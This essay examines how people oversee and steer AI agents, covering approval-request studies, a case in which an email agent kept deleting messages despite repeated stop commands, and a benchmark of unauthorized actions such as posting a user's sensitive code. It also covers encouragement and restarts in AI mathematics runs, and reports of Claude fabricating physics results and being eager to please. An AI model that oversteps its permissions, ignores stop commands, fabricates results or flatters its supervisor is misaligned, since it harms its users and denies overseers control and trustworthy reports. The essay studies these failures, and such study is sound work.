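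One group decided whether to allow each action. In a second group, a language model allowed harmless actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Group | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
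| Asked about everything | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| Screened by a model | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who still approved nearly half of them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved most of the overreaching actions they saw. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

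Approval fatigue doesn't fully explain these results. If people approve more carelessly with every request, the group with 18 requests should have approved the most overreaching actions, but it approved the fewest. The session may have been too short for fatigue to set in, since participants finished the study in about 11 minutes. But the group that was asked about everything spent about eight seconds on each decision, which leaves little time to compare a request with the assigned task.

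Some approvals may also reflect what people wanted. In the group asked about everything, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip. Nobody's real money or mail was at stake. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, so the differences between groups are less certain than they would be with fully random assignment.

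The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered, but participants chose them only 16 times. When someone is sure about a limit, a fixed refusal is safer than deciding later. Approval requests are then left for actions whose acceptability depends on the details, and these requests should be few. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents outside Claude Code, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Requiring approval for those alone would mean about one request per 125 actions.

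### The instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent used OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and ran on a Mac mini in her home. Her instruction included the words "don't action until I tell you to", according to her account in Willison, but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

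The screenshot Willison describes shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on and telling the agent at 6:01 not to do that. She told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent carried on, and she ran to the computer to end it. She had recognized the problem and had a little time to act, but she could not stop the agent from her phone.

Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. One command in the screenshot targeted emails from before February 15 that weren't on a list of emails to keep, so the agent probably didn't delete the entire inbox.

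Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary once the conversation outgrows the model's context window. The summary apparently left out her instruction. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which never grew large enough to trigger compaction. A useful trial would have run long enough to trigger it and included an attempt to stop the agent from a phone.

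According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the director had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed something. SmarterArticles (2026), in *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said that it did, and that it had violated the instruction. This isn't strong evidence against compaction as the cause, because she told the agent what the instruction had been when she asked.

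Agents also break rules that they have just read. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act for patients in long simulated cases, with a written guide explaining when they need consent. Agents that had read the guide still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that hadn't. In runs that achieved all their goals, the median first violation came 42% of the way through. This suggests that forgetting isn't the main cause, since it should make more of the first violations come late.

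### Exceeding authority in one run out of five

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents do something their user hasn't authorized. They collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

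Nothing in the test environment blocked the unauthorized action, and the agent could always finish the task without it. The researchers did 6,864 runs, using four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in the same harness.

Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents that finished the job had not necessarily stayed within their permissions, since 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorized action. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Current models may have had more training against attacks than against being too helpful.

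Zhang and colleagues measured the 19.2% rate on tasks built from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so it isn't the rate for everyday use. They counted only actions they had listed beforehand, so they may have missed others. Each run had a five-minute limit, and how the rate changes over a run of several hours is an open question.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The association remained after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and field of work. But the agents chose whether to ask, so an agent that is more cautious on a particular task may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The user was a language model that refused every unauthorized action the agent proposed. Yan's participants approved at least 40% of such actions, so asking would probably help less with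 real people.

Users seem to have more trouble with agents that don't ask than with agents that ask too much. Of the reports collected for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 4.2% described an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without permission, and 1.2% described unnecessary requests. The difference may be partly because people are more likely to complain about a lost file than about an extra question.

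A more reliable remedy is to enforce the limit outside the model. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built *Hedwig*, a coding agent whose harness decides when a change needs a person's review, and compared it with Claude Code on 11 changes. A language model judged that four of the changes needed review under a cautious developer's rules. Claude Code had the rules in an instruction file but let two of the four through without asking. Hedwig stopped for review on all four, and on two others that didn't need it.

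With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions, while Claude Code asked none. The test is tiny, and Claude Code can still enforce limits. Yan notes that it also has permission rules that the application itself applies, so a developer can put a firm limit there instead of in the instruction file. For a task like Yue's, read-only access to the inbox would have been enough, because an agent can suggest which emails to delete without having permission to delete them.

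## Encouragement, restarts and more computing time

Restarts, larger computing budgets and messages such as "keep going" can change an agent's result without adding any ideas, and the person using them doesn't need to understand the work. They keep the agent from stopping early, which matters because agents often quit with most of their time left, as they did in the research-engineering runs of Zheng and colleagues. They can also offset a model's low estimate of its own chances. Models learn from human writing that famous problems defeat nearly everyone, so an agent may list the obstacles instead of attempting a proof. Each restart also gives the agent another attempt, which can turn a small chance of success into a fairly good one.

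### The zeta-function run

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and in August 2026 a research version of Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explains that even 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because a few of the infinitely many zeros could still lie off the line.

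Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the engineer behind the Bun rewrite, began the run by asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Sumner is not a mathematician. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner then told it to try again, and one Claude agent spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. According to Anthropic, Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which seems to have helped Claude overcome its initial skepticism.

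Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, is more specific. The second session began as a fresh conversation. The first had left files with 106 ideas that had passed its own tests, and the coordinating agent read them and told Sumner that none was a partial proof. This was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder", it wrote. Sumner pressed it to attack the problem anyway. These were the messages that moved the session along:

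| Sumner's message | Kind of input | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| To resume work on the hypothesis | Choosing the problem, pushing | The agent finds no partial proof in the old files |
| To "explore new frontiers", with three mathematical suggestions | Pushing, directing | 13 lines of attack, none successful |
| "Let's do all rungs now" | Directing | The agent starts every step on a list it had written, including one it called a "moonshot" |
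| To find "more ideas and directions" | Pushing | Seven new ideas, one of which leads to a bound of one half |
| "Push it to ⅔" | Directing | Two subagents try, and one succeeds |
| "Keep going" | Pushing | Three more subagents, none of which helps to reach two thirds |

None of Sumner's three suggestions contributed to the proof, so they don't reduce Claude's credit for it. The instruction "Let's do all rungs now" contained no mathematics but may have mattered more. The moonshot also failed, but it revealed an odd property of the problem. The coordinating agent ignored this property for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for new directions and the agent based one on it.

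The bound of one half came from a counting argument. A subagent constructed a matrix that it could compute from the prime numbers alone. Each zero on the line gives the matrix at most one positive eigenvalue (one of the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space). A pair of zeros off the line also gives it at most one, although it counts as two zeros. Among a large number N of zeros, let *a* be on the line and let *b* pairs be off it. The primes show that at least ¾N eigenvalues are positive, so

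a + b ≥ ¾N and a + 2b ≤ N

Doubling the first inequality and subtracting the second gives a ≥ ½N.

The figure of ¾ depends on two quantities, the sum of the eigenvalues, which is about N, and the sum of their squares, about 4/3 N. Another subagent found an inequality that gets more out of the same two:

a ≥ 4 × (sum) − 2N − (sum of squares) = 4N − 2N − 4/3 N = ⅔N

A better choice of test functions then raised this to about 67.2%.

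The coordinating agent supplied the matrix and the targets, but in both cases its instructions favored a different method from the one that worked, which the subagents found themselves. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found*, which reproduces the logs of both subagents, notes that no human text reached the subagent that found two thirds. It also shows that a server error stopped this subagent minutes after it had written down the proof. The coordinating agent read the unfinished files, checked the proof and resumed the subagent within eight minutes, in what was perhaps the most valuable restart of the run.

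Of the 60 subagents, 2 found the key ideas, 30 tried approaches that failed or went unused, 13 checked other agents' work, 1 searched the literature and 1 wrote the paper. The post says that the remaining 13 contributed ideas to the two key agents, but the detailed account assigns 7 of them to other results and tools. Of the other 6, only 3 had written reports that a key agent was instructed to read.

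The proof also draws heavily on work by Aryan, by Bombieri, and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, all of which Anthropic credits.

People were also needed to check the proof. One of Claude's own referees was almost certain of the new inequality but put the chance that the full result held at only about 40%. In *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, Alpöge and Furman (2026) state that Claude discovered and wrote the argument, and that they verified and take responsibility for it. Claude also produced a Lean version with another staff member. Lamzouri (2026) has since proved the same bound with a simpler argument in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*.

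The published theorem is stronger than the one in the session's last draft. The draft showed that two thirds of the zeros are on the line and that half are both on the line and simple (not repeated), while the paper proves that two thirds are both. That improvement came after the session, so we can't tell from a count of Sumner's messages whether anyone prompted it.

### The Jacobian counterexample

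A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture is that if such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who later helped verify the zeta proof, posted a counterexample in three variables that Claude Fable 5 had found. Its factor is −2 everywhere (the minus sign means that the map also mirrors space), but it sends three different points to the same point, so no map can undo it.

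Anthropic mentions in a footnote that the prompt for this result included similar encouragement, but doesn't give the prompt or say how many attempts failed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who cautioned that this was not a one-line prompt and that such a search takes real insight. Naskręcki was still waiting for a full write-up, so this was an outsider's judgment.

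People chose the problem. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*, Roytburg (2026) reports that the mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested it to Alpöge. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that machines are still "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions.

It is harder to say whether the encouragement was necessary. An OpenAI researcher said that an internal version of the company's Codex model had found essentially the same counterexample on its own, according to The Next Web. If so, another strong model could find it without Alpöge's prompt, but OpenAI's prompt might have been just as encouraging. A hobbyist's attempt to have Fable rediscover the map doesn't settle the matter either. In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, SonOfLilit directed the model with hints taken from the known answer, such as to look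 for a map that sends three points to one.

Searching for counterexamples is especially suitable for pushing an agent to keep trying, because a computer can check each candidate in moments. A program can pick out the one that works from a thousand candidates, but a thousand attempts at a long proof would be too many for people to read.

### Ten attempts at 5 percent

Donald Knuth's *Claude's Cycles* (2026) describes how Filip Stappers gave Claude a problem Knuth had been working on: splitting the connections of a certain kind of network into three closed routes, each visiting every point once. Claude found a construction for networks of odd size. Stappers had to restart it after errors, which lost some of its earlier results, and repeatedly remind it to record its progress.

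Restarts can help a lot if the attempts are independent. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

It takes 14 attempts to have an even chance and 45 to reach 90%.

Real attempts are not independent. They use the same model, often with the same prompt, so they tend to favor the same approaches and overlook the same things. A 5% success rate across many problems may also be an average of problems that the model can sometimes solve and others that it never will. The more the problems differ, the less restarts achieve:

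| What lies behind the 5% average | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Every problem has a 5% chance per attempt | 40% |
| Half have a 10% chance, the rest none | 33% |
| One in 10 has a 50% chance, the rest none | 10% |
| The model always solves one in 20, and never the rest | 5% |

Failures should therefore make a person less willing to pay for another attempt. In the second row, if a problem is still unsolved after ten attempts, there is only a 26% chance that the model can solve it, and the next attempt has a 2.6% chance of success. Another attempt is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than the cost of about 39 attempts, compared with 20 before the first attempt.

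Later attempts can also benefit from earlier ones. Suppose only one of 20 possible approaches works, and the agent picks one at random for each attempt. If it keeps no record of what it has tried, it has a 40% chance of finding the working approach within ten attempts and a 64% chance within twenty. Keeping a list and never repeating an approach raises those chances to 50% and 100%. This is a good reason for Stappers's reminders, and for keeping the notes safe from a crash.

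But a list of failures can also mislead. If a note wrongly rules out an approach, agents will avoid it in later attempts, even when it would have succeeded. In the zeta run, a bare note that the moonshot had failed would have left out the property that led to the proof. Agents should record why an attempt failed and what they learned from it.

### Could a timer have sent the messages?

*Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros* (2026) describes the zeta proof as "discovered autonomously by Claude". That is fair if it means that no person supplied the ideas in the proof, but the run as a whole was not autonomous, because a person urged Claude on throughout.

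The case for a timer is fairly strong. None of the messages that led to the proof contained mathematics beyond a target. The coordinating agent had guessed that "Push it to ⅔" would be the next request three minutes before Sumner typed it, so the message gave it very little information, measured in bits.

On the other hand, Sumner picked a problem that most mathematicians wouldn't attempt, rejected the agent's assessment that it had nothing to build on, and kept the search going after a day of almost entirely negative results. A timer that sent only "keep going" might have produced more of the same approaches, whereas Sumner asked for *new* directions when the agent had exhausted its old ones. In its account, Claude called the human part "thin in content and decisive in direction".

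A timer could probably have replaced most of the individual messages, especially if its script included "try everything on your list" and "propose new approaches". Someone would still have had to choose the problem and decide how long to keep going. Refusing to stop did contribute, but a person could have made that decision in advance by setting the timer to 54 hours, the length of the second session.

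The agent's pessimism was justified, since it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis in that session and nobody had asked it at the start for a better bound. The encouragement may have worked simply by making the agent launch more subagents, whatever it thought its chances were. The agent also remained usefully skeptical when the bound of one half came back, telling Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong" and sending the proof to three referees.

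Two successes don't show how often this kind of pushing works, because Anthropic doesn't say how many other famous problems its staff pushed Claude to attempt without success.

### A scripted comparison

To measure the uplift of Sumner's messages, someone would have to rerun the work with neutral replacements. The most informative experiment would give the same agent the same problems under five conditions:

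- *Nothing*: the run ends when the agent first stops.
- *Neutral*: each time it stops, a script replies "Noted."
- *Timer*: the script replies "Keep going."
- *Encouragement*: the script replies "Keep going. I believe you can do this."
- *Person*: a non-mathematician replies freely.

The last four need the same limit on computing time, because otherwise a better result could come from more attempts rather than better messages. The researchers should write the scripts before seeing any results, because a script written after the zeta run could contain "Push it to ⅔". The problems would also need to be new, since later models may have been trained on the published proof.

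If the neutral script does as well as the timer, the agent needed only another turn. If the encouragement and the timer produce different results, the wording matters. If the person does better than all the scripts, then what Sumner asked for, and when, probably contributed.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. With 60 runs per condition, repeating both zeta sessions under only two conditions would take about 3.7 billion output tokens. Saving the state of a run just before an important message and branching from there would take less computation. The subagent that reached one half took three and a half hours, so the time of one full session could fit many branches from the request for new directions.

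Existing experiments answer only parts of the question. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested various motivating messages on Mistral 7B, a small model. Encouragement raised the model's rating of its own motivation from 81 to 88, but hardly changed its performance score (5.11 without encouragement, 5.10 with it) or the length of its answers. This is a reason not to trust what a model reports about its motivation, but it is weak evidence about long runs, in which an agent decides for itself when to stop.

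*Trust Over Fear* (2026) tested how the standing instructions of coding agents affect their debugging. The framing of the instructions appeared to influence how much effort the agents put into investigating and when they stopped searching. Threats did not motivate the agents, although a popular collection of prompts includes the threat that a better model will replace them if they fail.

*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) is the closest match to the proposed comparison. It compares agents that receive no user message with agents whose user is silent, says "Okay, continue.", expresses trust and adds "Keep going", or asks whether they are confident in what they just did. None of these messages contains help with the task. But the study looks at whether persistence leads agents to break rules, not whether it helps them succeed.

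It also shows how difficult it is to find an agent that isn't being told to keep going. The harness it used, Hermes Agent, has built-in instructions to keep working until the task is complete, and how much instruction it gives depends on the model. The harness also sends three automatic messages in the user's name, two of which ask the agent to keep going, and the researchers had to turn these off.

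*Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which also studies rule violations, builds pushing into its harness. When an agent stops too early, the software sends it back to work, up to six times, with a notice that the message is not from the user. A run could therefore include six pushes and no human messages after the first prompt.

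## Supplying the ideas in a research task

Directing research takes knowledge of the task, because the message has to contain something the agent can use. A script could send "keep going" without that knowledge. The agronomists with the failing harvest model might suggest starting with a simpler setting, such as a single farm with one kind of soil, or combining two ideas, such as soil depth and the timing of the rain. If the agent reports that the errors are correlated with fertilizer use, an agronomist who remembers that two farms changed their bookkeeping that year can reject the lead in one sentence. Somebody also has to decide when a result is believable, perhaps only after the model has correctly predicted the harvest in a dry year left out of its training data.

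The most famous research result of 2026 depended on this kind of steering, though it's unclear how much. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Claude had shown that about two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, with encouragement but no useful ideas from a person. The new proof covers all of them. Nobody seriously disputes that Alpöge directed the work, but people disagree about whether Claude needed him.

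### What Alpöge credits to himself and to Claude

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the statement that Alpöge published with the proof.

Mathematicians had long ago proved an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials over a finite number system take the place of whole numbers. There the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation, and Stepanov found a clever way to do it. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, even if a root of multiplicity m counts m times. (For example, (x − 2)³ has the root 2 with multiplicity three.) If some nonzero polynomial has each of the N solutions as a root of multiplicity m, then

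mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

A polynomial can put a tighter limit on the number of solutions if each solution is a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 1,000 that has each solution as a root once shows that there are at most 1,000 solutions, while one of degree 1,200 that has each as a root ten times lowers the limit to 120. The usual way to make the roots repeat is to use derivatives, since a repeated root is also a root of the derivative. Whole numbers have no derivative, so Alpöge needed a substitute.

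The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another in a different space. Each lift replaces some extra multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge said this was the suggestion that would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

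| Part of the work | Who gets the credit in Alpöge's account | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, who had planned since his student days to work on it | Whether Claude would ever have tried it |
| A determinant that fits Stepanov's method, the first entry in the timeline | OpenAI, which released it on October 6 | How much OpenAI's staff steered the model behind it |
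| Combining two ideas from a toy setting, one of them new | Alpöge | Whether Claude had a part in the new idea |
| Moving to the analogous situation in the real problem | Alpöge | How many messages this took, and how specific they were |
| Chaining theta lifts | Both | Who proposed it first |
| The length of the chain | Claude | What Alpöge had asked |
| Most of the progress near the end | Claude | How much of it Alpöge could judge |

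The first row may matter more than it seems, because an agent that chose problems by its own estimates would probably have chosen a different one. In a forecast that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude gave this kind of effort a 0.05% chance of working within 40 days.

By the end, Alpöge was working outside his own field. He admits he knows little about the kind of symmetric functions the final argument relies on, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He attributes his awe to dozens of unspecified moments like the √X suggestion.

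The timeline covers the 41 days from October 6 to November 16, but it's a weak record of who did what. Claude compiled it after a search, and Alpöge paraphrased the parts he understood less well. The early entries list mathematical steps but not who thought of them. The timeline also leaves out most of the false leads. On October 20, for example, the work switched for good to the weighted count of primes, which presumably meant giving up another approach. It would be useful to know whether Alpöge or Claude saw that the earlier approach was hopeless. Alpöge had written a longer, more confused account of the search, but cut it on another mathematician's advice. That probably made the statement easier to read, but the rejected ideas were some of the best evidence of his contribution.

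### What the Lean check settles

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because a written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Williams (2026) estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, so no one needed to read it all to know that it was right. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

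*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

A proof checker can establish whether the proof is correct but not who contributed what, because it receives only the finished code. It would accept the same file whether Alpöge had dictated every line or typed one sentence and left the rest to the AI.

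The length of the code isn't a good measure of who contributed what either. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. It also passed Rubinstein's checks. Most of the original lines were therefore unnecessary, and counting how many each contributor wrote would mainly have measured who wrote the unnecessary ones.

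Dividing the credit properly requires knowing which ideas made the proof work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying of the situation in late November, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has begun a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but its draft of November 22 still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. Once mathematicians have digested the argument, the toy setting may turn out to be central to it, or to be a step that the finished proof no longer needs. Even such a step can be decisive for finding a proof, so understanding the argument wouldn't settle how Claude would have done without the toy setting.

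### Whether Claude needed Alpöge

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have solved the problem alone. He notes that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician with expertise in AI, guided the work extensively over months. He also quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy as saying that Alpöge "made all the right (life) choices at the right time".

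Marcus is right to correct people who thought that Claude had worked alone. But this doesn't show that Claude needed the guidance, since even excellent guidance gives no uplift if the agent would have succeeded without it. Szegedy's remark doesn't help much, because a "life choice" could mean joining Anthropic or picking the problem as easily as directing the search. Marcus also mentions the human work behind Lean and its library Mathlib, which has over two million lines. That is a good point about what the result implies for AI in other fields, but an unguided agent would have had the same library, so it isn't evidence that Claude needed Alpöge.

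Other writers emphasize the model's role. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says that Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove it. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the proof to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) notes that Alpöge gave Claude more of the credit.

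There is a fairly strong argument that Claude could have managed alone, though it doesn't follow from the points above. By Alpöge's account, Claude's progress sped up when the work left his area of expertise, whereas it should have slowed if Claude had depended on an expert throughout. One of the starting ideas had also come from OpenAI's release, and most of the results in that release took a single prompt. One of those results was a weaker form of the hypothesis. This weaker form says that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, where mathematicians could previously rule out only a distance of 1/2 or more. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have since unpacked that proof. So models were already finding deep results about these zeros without an expert like Alpöge.

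Agents are weakest at the start of the search, where one that is excellent at finishing an argument can still have almost no chance of picking the right setting for it. The October release also gives Marcus some support. OpenAI published only the weaker result, and it would hardly have held back the full hypothesis, so a single prompt probably wasn't enough for that model at that time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report by Konstantin Kakaes that draws the same contrast between OpenAI's single prompts and Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work. But OpenAI used a different model, which didn't have the October results to start from.

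Alpöge's testimony is good but limited evidence. Mathematicians rarely give away credit for a problem they have wanted to solve since childhood, but he works for the company that sells Claude, so he isn't a neutral witness to its abilities.

Neither side has the evidence that would settle the matter. Transcripts would show whether "I guided us to the right situation" refers to one sentence or two weeks of corrections. The computing budget would show how widely Claude searched. If Claude tried a thousand settings and Alpöge noticed the good one, he contributed more by selecting than by directing. The most important evidence would be unguided attempts, in which the same model starts from the October results but is told nothing about the toy setting. Neither Marcus nor his opponents cite any such attempts, successful or failed.

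To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were 20 plausible toy settings and 10 ideas to try in each. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, which gives 20 × 45 = 900 combinations of a setting and two ideas. Naming the right one supplies log2(900) ≈ 9.8 bits. If Claude had a 10% chance of finishing the proof when given that combination, its chance after choosing one at random would have been at least 0.1/900, or one in 9,000.

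Anthropic would need about ten runs on average with the hint, but might need as many as 9,000 without it, each perhaps weeks long. Häggström and Marcus could then both be right, Häggström that the ability was in the model and Marcus that nobody would have seen the proof this year without Alpöge. Claude would need far fewer runs if it had a better-than-random sense of which combinations to try, and the real disagreement seems to be about how good that sense is.

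### A physics calculation in 110 drafts

A smaller project by the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz had better results. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a real calculation using only text prompts, without touching any files himself.

When an electron and a positron collide at high energy, they can produce sprays of other particles. The C-parameter is a number that describes the shape of the result, from 0 for two narrow jets in opposite directions to 1 for particles spread evenly in all directions. Physicists predict how often each value occurs by adding a series of corrections, which normally get smaller. At 0.75 the predicted curve has a kink, the Sudakov shoulder, and the method breaks down. Close to the kink, each correction is larger than the one before by roughly

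0.12 × (ln 1/d)²

where 0.12 is the strength of the force involved and d is the distance from the kink (leaving out constant factors). At d = 0.01 this is about 2.5, so the corrections grow and their sum is nonsense. Schwartz wanted Claude to fix this by "resummation", which adds up the largest parts of all the corrections at once.

He had dreamed of doing it with one prompt. In the version he gives in the account Anthropic published, he names the quantity, the kink and the accuracy he wanted, then asks for a derivation, a comparison with earlier results and numerical checks against a simulation program called EVENT2. Somebody without training in the field couldn't have written that prompt, even though it reads like a request to do everything.

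The real project took two weeks instead of the usual year, with more than 110 drafts (about eight a day), 36 million tokens and over 40 hours of computing on Schwartz's own machine. The number of drafts suggests how often he sent the work back, but it isn't a count of errors, because some drafts may have changed only the wording.

Claw Times adds that the project took 270 sessions and over 52,000 messages. Over two weeks, that would be about 3,700 messages a day, or five a minute for twelve hours a day. Schwartz can't have typed most of them, so they must have come mainly from Claude and its tools. Even when a project has figures for every session, they can give a false idea of the human share if nobody counts the human's messages separately.

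BestHub's *Harvard Physicist Uses Claude 4.5 to Write a Top‑Journal QCD Paper* reports that Claude sometimes fabricated results, which made intensive human checking necessary. Schwartz calls Claude "fast, indefatigable, and eager to please". Eagerness to please is a risk in a research assistant, because if a supervisor obviously hopes that two curves will agree, the assistant may produce curves that agree even when the correct ones don't.

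A supervisor without physics training would have missed much of this, since an invented number looks just like a calculated one. Such a person might ask for a comparison with EVENT2 and be reassured by a perfect match, but the comparison is useful only to someone who knows where the two should differ. A perfect match at the kink would be a bad sign, because EVENT2 uses the method that fails there. The finished prediction should differ from EVENT2 at the kink and match it further away.

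Schwartz had protected himself by choosing a problem he was confident he could do alone. AgentLab's *Vibe Physics* puts the problem at the level of a second-year graduate student and concludes that expertise was still essential for judging accuracy. Alpöge, by contrast, couldn't check the last part of his proof from his own knowledge, so he relied on Lean to check it. Physics has no equivalent of Lean for most questions, so a physicist who let an agent run as far beyond their own expertise as Alpöge did would have no good way to tell whether to believe the result.

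Opus 4.5 was about a year old by December 2026, and a current model would probably need fewer corrections on the same calculation. The supervisor's job may not be any easier, though, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Why the same message is worth more from an expert

If an expert and a novice send an agent the same words at the same moment, the words have the same effect, because the agent sees nothing else from them. It may give more weight to someone who says they are a professor. The expert's messages are more useful on average because the expert more often sends the right one at the right time.

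Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 steps are wrong, and the agent redoes every step that someone objects to with a message like "That step looks wrong."

| Who is objecting | Objects to wrong steps | Objects to right steps | Objections in all | Share of objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 22 | 82% |
| Novice | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 44 | 27% |
| Someone tossing a coin | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 | 20% |

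The novice sends twice as many messages as the expert, makes the agent redo 32 good steps and still misses eight errors. The novice steered more by message count, but most of that steering was harmful or useless.

The same applies to ideas. Suppose only one of 50 simpler settings leads to progress. A mathematician might name it immediately, while someone picking at random would name it about once in 50 tries. To measure what the expertise added, one would have to let someone without it write the messages and see how much less often the agent succeeds. Replacing the mathematician's message with "Noted" isn't enough, because a lucky student could have sent the same message.

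This makes it hard to interpret a report that an agent needed only "a little guidance". The phrase usually describes how much effort the guidance took, and giving good advice takes an expert very little effort. A missing comparison may be so obvious to Schwartz that pointing it out hardly feels like a contribution.

Some of an expert's guidance never appears in their messages. If an agent proposes ten approaches and the expert replies "try the seventh", the log records the choice but not why the other nine were bad. If the expert reads a wrong claim and doesn't build on it, the log doesn't even record that choice.

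Experts can also overrate their own contribution. They may remember the hint that came just before the breakthrough and forget the many that led nowhere, or assume that the agent used a suggestion when it had already found its own approach. The three mathematical suggestions in the zeta run contributed nothing to the proof, but without the logs, people could easily have believed that the expert and the agent had worked it out together.

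"A little guidance" can therefore mean a few encouraging words that a timer could have sent, or ten bits of information that saved thousands of runs. If Alpöge named the toy setting in a ten-word message, a log would show the message but not the years he had spent learning which settings were worth trying.

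## Reconstructing the steering behind a claim of autonomy

Outsiders rarely see the log of a run. They usually have a result, a claim that an agent produced it alone, and perhaps a quarrel about that claim on social media. They can still work out a good deal of what people contributed, in five steps:

1. *List the possible inputs.* For each of the six kinds of human input, from choosing the problem to checking the result, write down what somebody could have supplied, even if no one has mentioned it. Add anything useful that the agent could have looked up or met in training.
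2. *Date them.* An input that came after the result can't have contributed to it.
3. *Compare independent accounts.* Ten articles about one press briefing are a single account. People's statements deserve more weight when they weaken their own case.
4. *Look for traces in the output.* Comments, names and odd choices can give away where a piece of work came from.
5. *Grade what remains unknown.* For each gap, ask how likely the input is and how much it could have helped.

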